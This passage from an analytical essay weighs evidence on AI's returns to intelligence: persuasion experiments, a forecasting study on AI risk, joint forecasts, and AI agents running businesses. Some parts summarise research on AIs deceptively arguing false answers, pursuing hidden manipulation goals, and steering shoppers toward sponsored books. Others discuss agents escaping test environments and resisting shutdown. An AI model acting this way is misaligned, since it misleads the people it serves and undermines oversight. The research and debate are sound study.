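Skeptics can therefore discount less of this evidence. AI can change what people do as well as what they say, and in the donation study it did so better than professionals. But the actions required little of participants, who were paid to take part in the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that a 14-minute exchange is hard to reproduce when people aren't paid for their attention. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor noted in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened. Campaigns now reportedly use AI to text back and forth with voters, so better evidence from outside the laboratory may come soon.

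### Longer acquaintance and the proponents' discount

Proponents have the opposite complaint, that one conversation with a current model understates what a strategic agent could do. Such an agent could choose whom to approach, build trust over months and wait for a good moment.

Familiarity does not always help the persuader. In the quiz, Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about a point with each question. After people were confident that Claude had argued for a wrong answer, they followed it 61 percent of the time instead of 73. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference.

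In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied how feedback affects an AI's ability to persuade people. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI. If they learned the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for one that had always been right. Without feedback, the AI that had always been wrong persuaded them 48 percent of the time, and the one that had always been right did no better.

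The study also tested something close to the strategy that worries proponents, in which an AI is honest until a lie really matters. In some conversations, an AI that had given correct advice four times argued for a false answer on the fifth question. It was still highly persuasive, though only 24 students faced this combination. A good record also helped AI advisers more than human ones. A deceptive agent could exploit this, particularly in matters such as long-term policy, where nobody finds out soon whether the advice was right.

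An AI adviser can also steer people without openly arguing. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes AI shopping assistants that were told to promote sponsored books. The assistants used superlatives and emotional praise far more often for those books than for the alternatives, which they described flatly or with warnings.

Averages can also mislead, because an AI seeking power would not need to move a whole population by 13 points if it could find one unusually persuadable person with the right access. In the quiz, some people followed Claude's suggestions on 10 percent of questions and others on all of them. Ten questions are too few to measure any one person's gullibility precisely, but the variation is probably not all luck. Human fraudsters also look for susceptible people, but unlike an AI, they cannot talk to thousands at once.

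Proponents can thus reasonably discount this evidence, but doing so provides no evidence that a strategic agent would succeed. Access to personal information about the audience is a popular explanation of how AI might become far more persuasive, but it turned out to add little. Proponents need experiments in which an AI's influence grows over weeks or months, but so far the measured effects mostly shrink over time.

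### How close the results come to the prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor's wording requires trained human rivals, an action, and a cost to the person who takes it. The main experiments each lack something:

| Experiment | Trained human rivals? | Real action? | Against the person's interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz with paid persuaders | No | Yes | Yes, but only slightly lower pay |
| Policy conversations with debaters | Yes | No | No |
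| Petitions | No human rivals | Yes | No clear cost |
| Donations to Save the Children | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, and at most £1 |

The donation study comes closest to testing the prediction. Giving money away is against a person's financial interest, and the AI's threefold advantage over professionals is surely meaningful. But many people are glad to give to children's charities, and persuading someone to donate a small bonus doesn't show that an AI could persuade them to ruin themselves. The canvassers also worked alone, whereas the prediction emphasized teams with simple tools.

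The prediction as worded therefore still stands, but the reasoning behind it now looks weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor thought trained people were already close to the limit of how persuasive anyone could be. But in text conversations about policy, AI moved opinions about one and a half times as far as elite debaters did, so those debaters were not near the limit. Someone who shared Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning should now be less confident that trained people would match AI when the stakes are higher.

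In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro hidden goals in conversations about policy, finance and health, in experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model changed participants' beliefs and behavior, by amounts that varied by topic and country. But the researchers had no human persuaders for comparison, and they kept the possible harm small because they considered it indefensible to hurt participants. Since a direct test at high stakes would be unethical, evidence about people acting seriously against their own interests will probably have to come from real frauds, where investigators could compare how much AI systems and human criminals steal.

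## Structured attempts to find evidence that would move both sides

Narayanan and Kapoor chose forecasting and persuasion as tests of their own view. In an adversarial collaboration, by contrast, people who disagree work out together, in advance, what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The institute's researchers published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in Risk Analysis in 2025.

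### Twenty-two people, eight weeks

The institute recruited two groups of eleven people, one concerned about AI risk and one skeptical. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The skeptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two subject experts. In an earlier tournament, all eleven skeptics had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1 percent.

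They argued about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. This is a different question from how much power intelligence brings, since someone could expect AI to become enormously powerful and do no harm. But the two questions overlap, because one of the main disagreements was whether killing everyone would still be difficult for a very advanced AI.

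The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other camp. They summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. By the end, both camps could list the other's best arguments much as the other camp listed them, so simple misunderstanding cannot explain much of the disagreement.

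The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned camp's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Much of even this small convergence was a response to the news. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

One skeptic thought there was a 50 percent chance that events in the next seven years would change their estimate, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. They realized that their estimate was already too low, and raised it from one in 100 million to one in ten million. The logic is sound, because a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. The scoring of cruxes relies on the same rule.

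### From 250 ideas to a score

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Every two weeks, the researchers turned about eleven of the best into precise questions, and participants spent around ten minutes on each. Four questions got about an hour.

For each crux, participants estimated how likely it was to happen and how likely a catastrophe would be if it did. The researchers then worked out what each person must believe if the crux did not happen:

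P(catastrophe if no) = [P(catastrophe) − P(crux) × P(catastrophe if yes)] / [1 − P(crux)]

They also needed a measure of disagreement. Plain subtraction treats the difference between 0.1 and 1 percent as trivial, although the second figure is ten times the first. They used a logarithmic measure instead, which for two people with probabilities p and q can be written as

D = (p − q) × [log(p / (1 − p)) − log(q / (1 − q))]

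with logarithms to base 10. D adds up what each person would gain in forecasting accuracy by adopting the other's view, if the other were right.

For the most successful crux, participants estimated the chance that METR, the group that measures AI time horizons, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. Of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, the median pair on this question had the aliases Blake and Yael.

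| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.4928 |
| Chance of catastrophe if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.6961 |
| Chance of catastrophe if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.4010 |

Blake gave the crux a 15 percent chance and Yael gave it 31.5 percent. The researchers combined these by taking the geometric mean of the odds. Blake's odds are 0.15 / 0.85 = 0.176 and Yael's are 0.315 / 0.685 = 0.460. The square root of their product is 0.285, which corresponds to a probability of 0.285 / 1.285, or 22.17 percent.

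The expected disagreement after the answer is known is therefore 0.2217 × 0.6961 + 0.7783 × 0.4010 = 0.4664, a little over 5 percent less than the present 0.4928. Rosenberg and colleagues report the reduction as 5.35 percent and convert it to 1.2 percentage points, apparently by taking 5.35 percent of the 22.7-point gap. Averaging the gaps in points directly gives about 21.7, which is only one point narrower.

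### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

If Yael's 31.5 percent probability for the crux is right, the expected gap is still 22.7 points. Yael cannot expect their own estimate to move in a particular direction, for the reason the skeptic with the one-in-100-million estimate noticed, and Blake's estimate hardly moves whatever happens. If Blake's 15 percent is right, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points. All of the expected narrowing comes from their disagreement about how likely the crux is.

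In general, two people who give a crux the same probability cannot expect its answer to bring them closer together, because any narrowing from one answer is at least balanced by widening from the other. A good crux is therefore one where people predict different outcomes but agree on what each outcome would mean. In another pair, Flint, a skeptic, gave the METR question a 1 percent chance, while Riley, from the concerned camp, gave it 55 percent. For them, the question would close 23 percent of the gap.

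A "yes" would not bring the camps to a middle estimate, either. Most of the convergence comes from the cases in which METR finds nothing and the concerned camp's median risk estimate falls from 25 percent to about 22.8 percent. The median skeptic would go from 0.1 to 1 percent after a "yes", but gave that answer only a 1 percent chance. Some concerned participants thought a "yes" would be reassuring, because it would show that evaluators could catch dangerous abilities in time.

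Still, some version of the METR question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, and no other question was best for more than seven. Some agents have gotten out of a test environment, but under the question's wording, that would not settle it unless evaluators also found that such systems could copy themselves, get resources and resist being shut down.

### Other people's minds, and a Millennium Prize problem

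The most informative question for each camp was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the skeptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5 percent or more by 2030. For the concerned camp, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. The median skeptic would not change their own estimate at all if the researchers did. One skeptic explained that the researchers had not convinced them so far, so it should not count for much if those researchers changed sides. Answering the question about alignment researchers would therefore be expected to widen the gap between the camps, by about 10 percent for the median pair.

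Participants were probably treating their peers' views as a sign that convincing evidence had turned up, which is reasonable. But this is a poor test for both sides because each side trusts different people.

Popular subjects of debate would also do little to bring the two camps together. The median participant in each camp would not change their estimate at all if the US economy grew by an average of 4 percent a year until 2030, or if AI-written apps reached Apple's top ten and AI-written review articles got into respectable journals. AI beating a team of ten superforecasters, which is close to what Alexander calls a great test case, would narrow the median pair's gap by less than 1 percent.

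One of the cruxes was whether, by 2030, AI would supply the key pieces of a solution to the Collatz conjecture or to one of the unsolved Hilbert or Millennium Prize problems. This already seems to have happened with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though the rules leave the decision to a panel. The median forecast had been 20 percent among skeptics and 10 percent in the concerned camp. The median skeptic expected to put the risk at 0.12 percent if it happened and 0.10 percent if it didn't. The concerned camp expected to be slightly *less* worried if it happened, with a median of 20 percent, compared with 23.75 percent if it didn't.

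In effect, both camps had discounted the 2026 proofs three years before they appeared. They might not stick to that, however. Patel changed his mind about AI timelines largely because of mathematics, and the study gives reasons to doubt that people know what would change their minds. One question was how high the risk would be if AI caused two disasters within three years, the second larger than the first. The concerned camp's median estimate was 37 percent after ten minutes' thought and 17 percent after an hour's, when individual answers ranged from 6 to 90. Concerned participants also expected most policy changes to barely change their estimates, yet three lowered theirs during the project because of political attention to AI.

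The 5 percent figure therefore measures how far people *think* the best crux would move them. With eleven people in each camp, much of the ranking below the top few questions is noise.

### The year 2450

The study's most relevant finding about returns to intelligence comes from a survey on the longer term. Both camps expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 percent among the skeptics and 88 percent in the concerned camp. Participants also gave a year by which AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future and would have at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned camp and 2450 among the skeptics, three of whom answered "never".

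These skeptics expected AI to outperform people at nearly all mental work this century, but to take another 350 years or more to gain that kind of power. They pointed to a long tail of important tasks that would still need people, the slow development of robots, and the chance that society would decline to use powerful AI widely. The skeptics' median probability for that last outcome was 20 percent, compared with 4 percent for the concerned camp.

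That seems to be only partly a disagreement about conversion, the step from capability to power. Exceeding people in 95 percent of domains is a much lower bar than the vast superiority proponents have in mind, and Rosenberg and colleagues list the skeptics' timeline for superintelligence as an open question. The skeptics may think AI needs some of the 350 years to become far more intelligent.

The two camps' forecasts for the next thousand years were surprisingly close. The skeptics gave a median 30 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction, a halving of the population or a collapse in human well-being, and the concerned camp gave 40 percent. They differed mainly on timing, with the concerned camp putting most of the danger before 2100 and the skeptics spreading it over centuries.

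Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that little of the disagreement is about what people will observe by 2030, and that much of it comes from broader worldviews. The skeptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and thought that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. The concerned camp started from the fact that large mammals disappeared from most continents after humans arrived, and thought that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. A concerned participant called these two styles "default-success" and "default-failure" reasoning. The concerned camp was also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments.

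Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned this last point. One replied that the concerned camp's preference for theory is a difference in worldview only if the camp reasons the same way about other subjects, and that it may otherwise be special pleading for AI risk. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because there are no historical examples to cite. If that reader is right, the preference for theory results from the disagreement and cannot explain it. To find out, the institute would have to study the same people in a different debate.

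### Scoring the 2022 forecasts

People who can't agree on what would change their minds might still defer to whoever has been more accurate. The skeptics in the 2023 study came from a tournament the institute had held the year before, with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither the superforecasters nor the experts materially changed the other group's views during the tournament's four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

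By the time of Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI. This is how much probability each had given to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best AI score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
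| Best AI score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, so each result favors the experts' picture of AI progress by a likelihood ratio of 2 to 4. Multiplying the four ratios would exaggerate the evidence, because fast progress in language models was behind all four results. The experts were also badly surprised, having given these outcomes an average probability of less than 25 percent.

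Outside AI, forecasts of fast change were often wrong. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple formula that extended existing trends.

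The tournament doesn't support deferring to the more accurate forecasters on long-run risk, because the correlations between people's accuracy and their estimates of the risks by 2100 were all close to zero. This is a weak test, since the questions ranged from hydrogen prices to nuclear weapons, and someone could be good at those and poor at judging AI. More results will come in 2030. For now, the results suggest that superforecasters are too cautious about what AI can do, but they give no direct reason to revise the skeptics' views about what AI's abilities will lead to.

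### A workshop that found nothing to argue about

In July 2025, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop held by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and found none. According to the joint statement Kapoor and colleagues published that November, this surprised everyone, because the participants disagreed "wildly" about the long run.

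The arithmetic of the 2023 study suggests that people who expect the same events cannot expect those events to bring their views closer together. Their views may even move further apart if they interpret the events differently, as happened with the figures on AI adoption.

In the statement, both sides agreed, for example, that AI would probably match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. They thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single system would do so on every benchmark that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had cited for their main models of 2025. But Narayanan and Kapoor added that these benchmarks are poor measures of the jobs they resemble, so a perfect score would not show that AI could do those jobs. The *AI 2027* team accepted that there was a gap between benchmarks and jobs but thought it was smaller. Benchmark scores therefore can't settle the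 dispute, because both sides expect high ones. Their joint forecast that AI would not discover new science by early 2029 couldn't settle it either, because its failure counted against both sides.

They also agreed on a good deal of policy, including that AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, that companies should disclose more, and that governments should watch for a secret burst of self-improvement. But *AI 2027* predicts that outside controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to keep helping.

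### Strong AGI as the dividing line

Most importantly, both sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. When AI takes over part of a job, people move to the parts that remain, and those parts limit how fast the whole job can be done. Both sides also agreed that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the results would not be normal at all.

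Narayanan and Kapoor concede less on the second point than it seems. Strong AGI would by definition match top humans at reliability and learning, which removes two of their main reasons for expecting slow effects. But they also deny that a company could build such a system in a laboratory by scaling up language models. They think it would require long interaction with the real world, which would limit the pace of development. If strong AGI arrived within a decade, they would accept that their view had failed or stopped being useful, though they think their framework might still hold if it came gradually.

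Each side can therefore keep its view for now. Proponents expect a fairly ordinary world until strong AGI arrives, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI with astonishing abilities that still can't reliably book a flight, so neither observation counts against the side that expects it. Almost any observation short of strong AGI is about equally likely under both views, so its likelihood ratio is near 1.

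The two sides' forecast dates offer a slow test. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Eli Lifland, their colleague at the AI Futures Project, gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, each two to four years later than in April, but still thought it more likely than not within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least fifty years. The first group's forecasts imply a probability of less than one half that strong AGI won't arrive by late 2035, and the skeptics' forecast implies a probability of nearly one. Its absence would therefore favor the skeptics by a ratio of a little over 2, while its arrival by then would be much stronger evidence for the other side. But if it never arrives, nobody will have learned what a much more intelligent machine could have done, and the argument about returns to intelligence will have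 changed little.

A footnote to the statement suggests a better opportunity for a test. The *AI 2027* team thinks AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI, especially if there is a long interval between AI matching top humans at most jobs and matching them at nearly all. The two sides' predictions would first diverge during such an interval. The footnote does not specify what the first abnormal effects would be, so the interval could serve as a test only if someone wrote them down beforehand.

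### Joint metrics

The statement ended with a note that its authors were still working together on metrics that could distinguish the two futures before either arrived. One reader asked whether AI would soon be able to handle complicated travel bookings after seeing ten examples instead of 10,000. This kind of question is promising because it concerns the reason Narayanan and Kapoor give for slow progress. If AI needs very little real-world feedback to learn a new task, a shortage of feedback will not hold it back for long. The two sides would still have to check that they expect different answers.

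Narayanan and Kapoor plan to build an early-warning system from their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which could also supply a joint metric. An alert alone would favor neither side, because both expect agents to keep improving. But proponents would expect a field to change much sooner after an alert than skeptics would. Both sides would need to publish their forecasts of that delay for particular fields before the first alert.

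## What the discounts share, and what evidence both sides could accept

A joint forecast will settle little if the losing side can set the result aside afterward, as both sides have done with much of the evidence so far. They nearly always object that the evidence comes from the wrong setting, covers the wrong range of ability, involves the wrong kind of system, or uses the wrong measure.

### Four complaints

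| Complaint | How skeptics use it | How proponents use it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong setting | Go and proof-checking lack the obstacles of politics and business | Hospitals are a poor guide to how fast an army or an AI company adopts AI |
| Wrong range | The gap between chimpanzees and people lies below the levels in dispute | Brilliant people are too similar to everyone else |
| Wrong kind of system | Chimpanzees lack the language and shared knowledge that AI already has | Current AI systems are not full agents |
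| Wrong measure | A benchmark is not a job, and moving a slider is not an action | Hours of use miss important decisions, and forecasting scores have little room to improve |

Each side makes all four complaints, so neither can object to them in principle. The two sides can only argue about whether a complaint is true of a particular case.

Some complaints are easier to answer than others. Persuasion researchers answered part of the skeptics' complaint about measures by adding petitions and donations to the usual rating scales. Answering a complaint about the setting takes a new experiment. A complaint that the range or the kind of system is wrong may be impossible to answer until somebody builds a different system.

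### Extrapolations each side allows itself

Proponents object when skeptics extrapolate from ordinary people through von Neumann to superhuman AI, because the data stop at the top of the human range. But the proponents' own extrapolation, from chimpanzees through people to superhuman AI, has the same limit. The chimpanzee comparison covers a wider range of intelligence, which is a fair reason to prefer it, but both extrapolations are guesswork above the human level.

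Skeptics object when proponents extend results from Go to governments, because the setting and the system are both too different. But one of the skeptics' own main arguments for slow effects extends the history of electric factories to AI. That history comes from an open setting, with rivals and reluctant managers, but it involves a different kind of system. Unlike an electric motor, strong AGI could advise the owner on how to rearrange the factory.

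Proponents also tend to accept the successes of current AI systems as evidence and set aside the failures. This is partly justified, because if one system can prove a theorem, later systems presumably can too, whereas a failure shows only what one system could not do. But this reasoning about abilities doesn't extend to power. If a system makes a fortune in a market this year, a better one may not do the same next year, because competitors improve as well.

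### Duhem and the speed of light

Some of this kind of inconsistency is probably bias. But people can also have good reasons to discount a great deal of evidence, because nobody ever tests a claim entirely by itself.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about a famous experiment on light. Physicists expected light to travel faster in water than in air if it consisted of particles, and slower if it consisted of waves. Foucault found that it travels slower in water. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains, Duhem denied that this refuted the particle theory. The prediction also depended on assumptions about how water and air act on the particles, and the experiment could not show which assumption was wrong. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument from physics to all knowledge.

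The claim that returns to intelligence are high likewise yields a prediction about this year's economy only when combined with assumptions about how agentic the AI systems are, what their owners let them do and how quickly other people respond. When the prediction fails, a proponent has to decide how much each assumption contributed to the failure.

Probability theory gives an answer. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, uses a formula from *The Bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) to show how a failed prediction should affect the main hypothesis:

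new probability = P × (1 − a) / (1 − aP)

Here P is the person's earlier probability for the hypothesis, and a is the probability they gave the background assumption if the hypothesis is true. The formula applies when the failure shows only that the hypothesis and the assumption can't both be true.

Suppose a proponent is 80 percent sure that returns to intelligence are high, but only 30 percent sure that today's AI systems are agentic enough to reveal it, and that the two beliefs start out independent. Suppose also that if both were true, some AI systems would have obvious independent power by now. Since none do, the proponent's confidence in high returns should fall to about 74 percent, and confidence that today's systems are agentic enough should fall to about 8 percent. The evidence counts mostly against the weaker belief, and Gershman stresses that this needs no wishful thinking.

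The same failure would lower the proponent's confidence much more if it happened later. If the proponent were 90 percent sure that the systems were agentic enough, the failure would reduce their confidence in high returns from 80 percent to 29. So a discount that is reasonable now can become unreasonable in three years, even if the argument for it hasn't changed.

### Who is playing white?

Two reasonable people can also move in opposite directions after seeing the same thing, though it is harder to see how. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) give a simple example in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*. Two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Because one thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is, they reasonably reach opposite conclusions about who is the better player.

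Jern and colleagues apply the idea to a 1991 experiment in which supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about a real breakdown that engineers had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and opponents that it was dangerous. Perhaps the supporters assumed breakdowns were inevitable and judged a plant by whether people could contain them, while the opponents thought a safe plant would not break down. News that developers caught an AI agent after it got out of its test environment could divide people in the same way.

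Two people's beliefs can move apart this way only if they also disagree about something else that affects the evidence, such as who has the white pieces. If they agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, their beliefs have to move in the same direction, however far apart they started. When Jern and colleagues generated such situations at random, beliefs diverged in about 5 to 12 percent of them. They claim only that the results of the nuclear experiment can't show that the participants reasoned badly, not that the participants reasoned well.

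The questions that could settle the AI dispute are often hard to identify. Narayanan and Kapoor write in AI as Normal Technology that a worldview's assumptions, vocabulary and ways of interpreting evidence reinforce one another, so contradictory worldviews can each seem almost true by definition to the people who hold them. Even so, the argument over AI adoption depends on whether AI's influence grows with the hours people spend using it or with the importance of the decisions they use it for. Researchers could study that without first settling anything about superintelligence.

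This also can't excuse all polarization. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, the philosopher Dorst argues that polarization may well be rational, but points out that people's beliefs often shift in a direction they could have predicted. Standard probability theory rules that out, because someone who expects to raise their estimate later should raise it now, as one skeptic in the 2023 study did. Proponents and skeptics could check for predictable shifts in their own beliefs by asking whether they would bet on becoming more convinced of their present view. If they would, something other than evidence is changing their beliefs.

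### Signs of an excuse

The philosopher Larry Laudan replied to Quine that protecting a belief from contrary evidence is always possible but often unreasonable. Astronomers twice protected Newton's theory by proposing an unknown planet. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Le Verrier and Adams proposed one, and observers found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, Le Verrier proposed another, Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it did not exist, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained Mercury's orbit.

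Le Verrier was wrong about Vulcan, but his proposal could be tested because it told astronomers where to look. The philosopher Imre Lakatos based a general rule on cases like these. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he thought scientists could reasonably protect a central theory by changing the assumptions around it, as long as the changes led to new predictions and some of these came true. Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation for AI's modest effects does fairly well by this standard. If barriers to adoption are limiting AI's effects, those effects should appear first where the barriers are low, and they do seem largest in software and inside the AI companies.

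A reason for discounting evidence is more suspect if people give it only after seeing the result. When two AI forecasters gave a treaty to slow AI a very low chance, Alexander decided that the question was too unusual for them. He had a reason, since AI experts have predicted AI's progress better than superforecasters, as he notes in Astral Codex Ten, but he could have given it before asking the question. But the lateness of an objection is only weak evidence against it. Good Judgment raised its objection about copied market prices only after AI had caught up, yet the objection was easy to check and was true of most entries.

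A discount that no condition would end is a worse sign, as when people say that current systems are not yet intelligent enough, or that diffusion takes time, without saying how intelligent the systems must be or how long diffusion should take. Even a stated condition may take a long time to be met. Critics of Copernicus pointed out that if the Earth moved, the nearer stars should seem to shift against the others. His followers could answer that the shift was too small to see, and they were right, but nobody measured it until 1838, almost three centuries after Copernicus published.

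The most useful sign of bias may be that people don't apply a discount to evidence they like. A skeptic who dismisses AI's effect on opinions because moving a survey slider has no consequences for the respondent has the same reason to doubt how much the effect had faded months later, since researchers measured that with a slider too. A proponent who says today's chatbots are the wrong kind of system to show the limits of AI has reason to be wary of citing those chatbots' influence on voters as a sign of what agents will do.

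One way to test a discount is to imagine the opposite result. If Leela had lost every game it played without a rook, would skeptics have dismissed the losses because chess is a closed world? If AI forecasters had stopped improving well below the human level, would proponents have blamed irreducible error?

A failed prediction should lower confidence even when the discount is reasonable. In Gershman's formula, a failed prediction has a likelihood ratio of 1 − a, or 0.7 for the proponent who gave the background assumption a 30 percent chance. If five predictions failed in a row, and the proponent blamed a new assumption of the same strength each time, confidence in high returns would fall from 80 percent to about 40. A proponent who is still 80 percent sure after explaining away all five has given those failures no weight.

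### What the evidence would need

Each complaint implies a requirement for evidence that both sides could accept. Answering complaints about the setting would require AI systems to act in an open world, where opponents can adapt and outsiders can take sides. Answering complaints about the system would require agents that work without human help. The test has to include performance above that of the best people, and it should cover several levels of ability because a single level can't show how returns change as ability rises. It should measure some form of power, such as control over money or other people's work, rather than a test score.

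All participants should also start with the same resources, or the test would not isolate the effect of intelligence. Before anyone sees the result, both sides should write down how likely each possible result is if returns to intelligence are high and if they are low, so that neither side can make excuses afterward.

The main bodies of evidence compare as follows:

| Evidence | Open setting with opponents | Acts alone | Beyond the human range | Equal resources | Measures power | Several levels of ability | Likelihoods in advance |
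|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go and chess | Opponents only | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Odds chess | Opponents only | Yes | Yes | AI has less | No | No | No |
| Proofs of open problems | No | Mostly | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| IQ, income and public office | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| People and other animals | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI in workplaces | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | No | Partly | Yes | No |
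| Forecasting contests | Open setting only | Yes | No clear lead | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Persuasion experiments | Partly | Yes | In text only | Partly | Barely | Yes | Partly |

Some of these entries are debatable. The proofs get a "partly" in the last column because the 2023 study asked both camps about a Millennium Prize problem in advance. Forecasting and persuasion also get a "partly" because Narayanan and Kapoor published predictions, though without probabilities.

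The two sides disagree about the combination of superhuman ability and power, and no row has a plain "yes" for both. Evidence about power comes from people and animals, and evidence about superhuman ability comes from games, proofs and short text conversations.

### Fifteen businesses and a lab-grown ruby

Markets are a natural place to look for the missing combination, and several groups have already put AI agents into real ones. The most ambitious attempt is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI systems invent their own businesses and compete for real profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first results. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business, a bank account, a debit card and no human help. The agents could not contact strangers to sell to them, and had to sell something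 customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

All 15 businesses lost money. One called Santa Picked Up made four sales and lost $177, and one that printed funeral programs made two and lost $503. Astra sold nothing but came first because it lost only $89 per business on average, and an agent that did nothing would have beaten all three.

This is evidence that the best public models are still poor at starting a business, but 77 hours is very short, and many successful companies had sold nothing by their fourth day. The result may also partly reflect how AI developers trained the models. Faisal reports that Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service, which suggests caution as much as a lack of ability.

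Anthropic's experiment *Project Deal* (2026) is less dramatic but comes closer to measuring returns to intelligence. Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and had AI agents buy and sell their belongings for them. Some versions of the market randomly assigned each person either the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 as an agent. Opus got $2.68 more for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the average price was about $20. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, while Haiku sold the same ruby for $35.

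With equal budgets, the more capable model gained roughly 12 or 13 percent on a typical deal. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. People rated the deals equally fair whichever model had made them, so they did not notice when an AI system was getting the better of them. This matters for the argument about conversion, because skeptics expect people to resist such a system. However, the stakes were small, and Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive. Two models also aren't enough to show whether the advantage grows or shrinks as models improve.

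### The same budget for every new model

A better test would combine these approaches. Whenever an AI company released a new flagship model, researchers would have it run, say, fifty separate businesses for a year with $10,000 each. At the same time, they would test two older models with the same tools and budgets, along with fifty human teams that could use ordinary AI tools. All would compete with established businesses for real customers.

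Running the older models in the same year as the newer ones matters, because otherwise a boom could look like an increase in ability. Changing only the model matters too. Anthropic had already tried successive models in a small shop in its San Francisco office, upgrading the AI shopkeeper's model after the first version lost money. But it made other adjustments at the same time, so an improvement in the shop's results would not show how much the better model had contributed.

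The main outcome would be the value of each business after refunds, debts and computing costs. Researchers would also record how much each business could borrow and how many people and firms it recruited, since these are closer to power than cash is. They would measure each model's ability separately, for instance by METR's time horizon, and plot the outcomes against that measure.

Before the start, both sides would agree on likelihoods. These are made up:

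| Result after a year | Probability if returns are high | Probability if returns are low | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newest model does no better than the older ones | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Better models do better, but by less each time | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The gains grow with each model, and the newest far outperforms the human teams | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |

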